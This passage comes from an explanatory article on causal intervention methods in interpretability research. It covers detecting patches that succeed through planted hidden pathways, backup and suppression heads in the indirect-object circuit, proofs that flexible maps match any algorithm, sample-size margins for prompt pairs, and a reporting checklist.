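        / typical logit difference on natural prompts
```

If the patch gives a logit difference of 3, the limits reduce it to 0.5, and 2.5 is typical, the score is 1. The detector correctly ranked patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism 82 to 100% of the time when the pathways pushed neurons outside their usual range. These cases are easy because the test checks for activity outside that range.

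It did much worse when Liu and Chen spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual. In the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A version that also compares combinations of neurons with nearby natural combinations reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but it did no better than guessing on pronouns in Qwen.

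Methods that search for an effective patch are especially likely to find a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help when they barred DAS from the directions that the model really uses. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes were still false.

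Liu and Chen also ran the detector on the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods relied on out-of-range activity, except in Qwen. There, about 30% of the successes on "is" and "are" relied on it when DAS couldn't use the main natural directions, though we can't be sure the mechanism was wrong even in those cases. The low figures are reassuring only about out-of-range pathways, because the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that stayed within range.

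### Components that compensate

Later components read the residual stream, so they can respond when an earlier state is replaced. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the correct answer's logit, and a later head adds 1.5 more than usual when that contribution is missing. Removing the earlier head then lowers the logit by only 0.5. This correctly measures the effect of the removal but understates the head's normal contribution. If the later head were frozen at its original output, the removal would lower the logit by the full 2.

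Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for this in the indirect-object circuit by corrupting the name mover heads and remeasuring the other heads. A negative number means corrupting the head helps the model predict the correct name.

| Head | Loss with the name movers intact | Loss with the name movers corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L10H2, backup head | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2, backup head | −0.36 | 0.24 |
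| L10H7, normally favours the wrong name | −1.25 | 0.27 |

L10H2 behaves like a typical backup head, taking over when the name movers are removed. But the largest change comes from L10H7, which normally makes the correct name less likely and stops doing so once the name movers are removed. Much of the apparent backup in this circuit may therefore be reduced suppression of the correct name.

Three of the four heads that Wang and colleagues had found most similar to the name movers hardly changed. Corrupting the name movers can't alter the output of one of these heads, L9H0, because none of the name movers is in a lower layer, so the causal graph has no path from them to it. One study replaced states with averages over many prompts and the other with states from a single corrupted prompt, which may explain some of their disagreement about the other heads.

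A small loss can also occur without any response if two components always supply the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that such redundancy can make a feature look dispensable even though the model uses it. Measuring the gain as well as the loss helps, as the figures for L9H9 show. Corrupting suspected substitutes together also helps, but researchers first have to guess which components can substitute for each other.

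Compensation also complicates Liu and Chen's detector, because keeping neurons within their natural range is itself an intervention that later layers can respond to. Liu and Chen warn that the detector may therefore overestimate how much the patches in Qwen depended on unusual activity.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

Some researchers test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They train a reversible map that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables, swap one variable between two prompts and translate the result back. If the network then gives the answer that the algorithm would give, the test counts as a success. DAS does this with a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match always exists under five assumptions:

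- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own.
- The network already solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

The assumptions suggest that this works because every state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can choose a state that leads to the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the test is meant to find in the network.

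These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost always give different inputs different hidden states, if we ignore rounding. The last assumption excludes networks that can't do the task, but their experiments found a match even in such networks. They tried to match Pythia models to an algorithm for the indirect-object task that has one variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, models with random weights reached 100% accuracy after swaps, although they couldn't do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

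Restricting the map to linear functions keeps the test informative, but it assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, and there is evidence that it encodes some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how flexible the map should be.

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that training can find it or that it will work on new inputs. This is only a partial defence, because the 100% result came from examples that the researchers had kept out of training. In a simpler task, however, one algorithm stayed at about 50% however flexible the map was. Sutter and colleagues think their map was still too small for it.

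One safeguard is to train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the map scores just as well on that copy, the original score isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Causal tracing and other methods that copy whole states avoid this problem because they don't train a map.

### How many prompts are enough?

Asiaee points out that an average effect refers to a stated population of prompts and set of interventions, and that changing either changes the claim. For example, swapping each variable of an algorithm with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5.

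Researchers who check the average as they go need more than the 738 pairs of prompts mentioned earlier. They can use a wider margin of error that remains valid at every check:

```
margin after n pairs = √( ln( π² n² / (3δ) ) / (2n) )
```

Here δ is the accepted probability of error. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires about 4,170 pairs. Asiaee also describes a method that adapts to how much the scores vary, which reduced the number of pairs needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in experiments.

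Researchers often look for more examples of a failure once they have found one, and this distorts a simple average of the test scores. Suppose a patch scores 0 on a rare kind of prompt, which makes up 10% of the population, and 1 on all other prompts. The true average is 0.9. If half of the tests follow the population and the other half use only the rare kind, 55% of the tests use rare prompts and the simple average is 0.45. Asiaee's correction multiplies each score by how common its kind of prompt is in the population, divided by how common it is in the tests. The ordinary prompts get a weight of 0.9/0.45 = 2, so the corrected average is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9.

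Testing many components also raises the chance of a false result. If a researcher estimates the effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and wants 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.05, the standard correction raises the requirement from 738 pairs to 1,732. These guarantees cover only the precision of the measurement, and a precise estimate can still include the effect of a hidden pathway.

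### What a careful study reports

In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues count a targeted replacement that changes the output as predicted as moderate evidence of a mechanism. For stronger evidence, they ask for further controls and for tests of other pathways that could explain the result. Taken together, the studies above suggest reporting:

- **The claim.** Is it that the state can control the answer, or that the model normally uses it? Which prompts and interventions does it cover?
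- **Both directions.** The gain from restoring and the loss from corrupting, with the interaction between them, and results for more than one kind of corrupted prompt.
- **Control replacements.** A replacement that should change nothing, a random change of the same size, and the effect on outputs that should stay the same.
- **Natural states.** Replacement values from real runs where possible, a check of activity in later layers as well as at the patched state, and tests in several contexts.
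- **Compensation.** The effect with later components free to respond and with them frozen, and the effect of corrupting likely substitutes together.
- **Reconstruction error.** A study that edits features from a sparse autoencoder should add only the edited difference to the original state. Replacing the state with a rebuilt one also removes everything that the autoencoder failed to capture.
- **The map.** How flexible any trained map is, how well it works on new inputs, and how well the same kind of map does on a network with random weights.
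- **The sample.** The number of prompt pairs, whether the researchers fixed it in advance, how many components they tested, and a margin of error that takes all of this into account.
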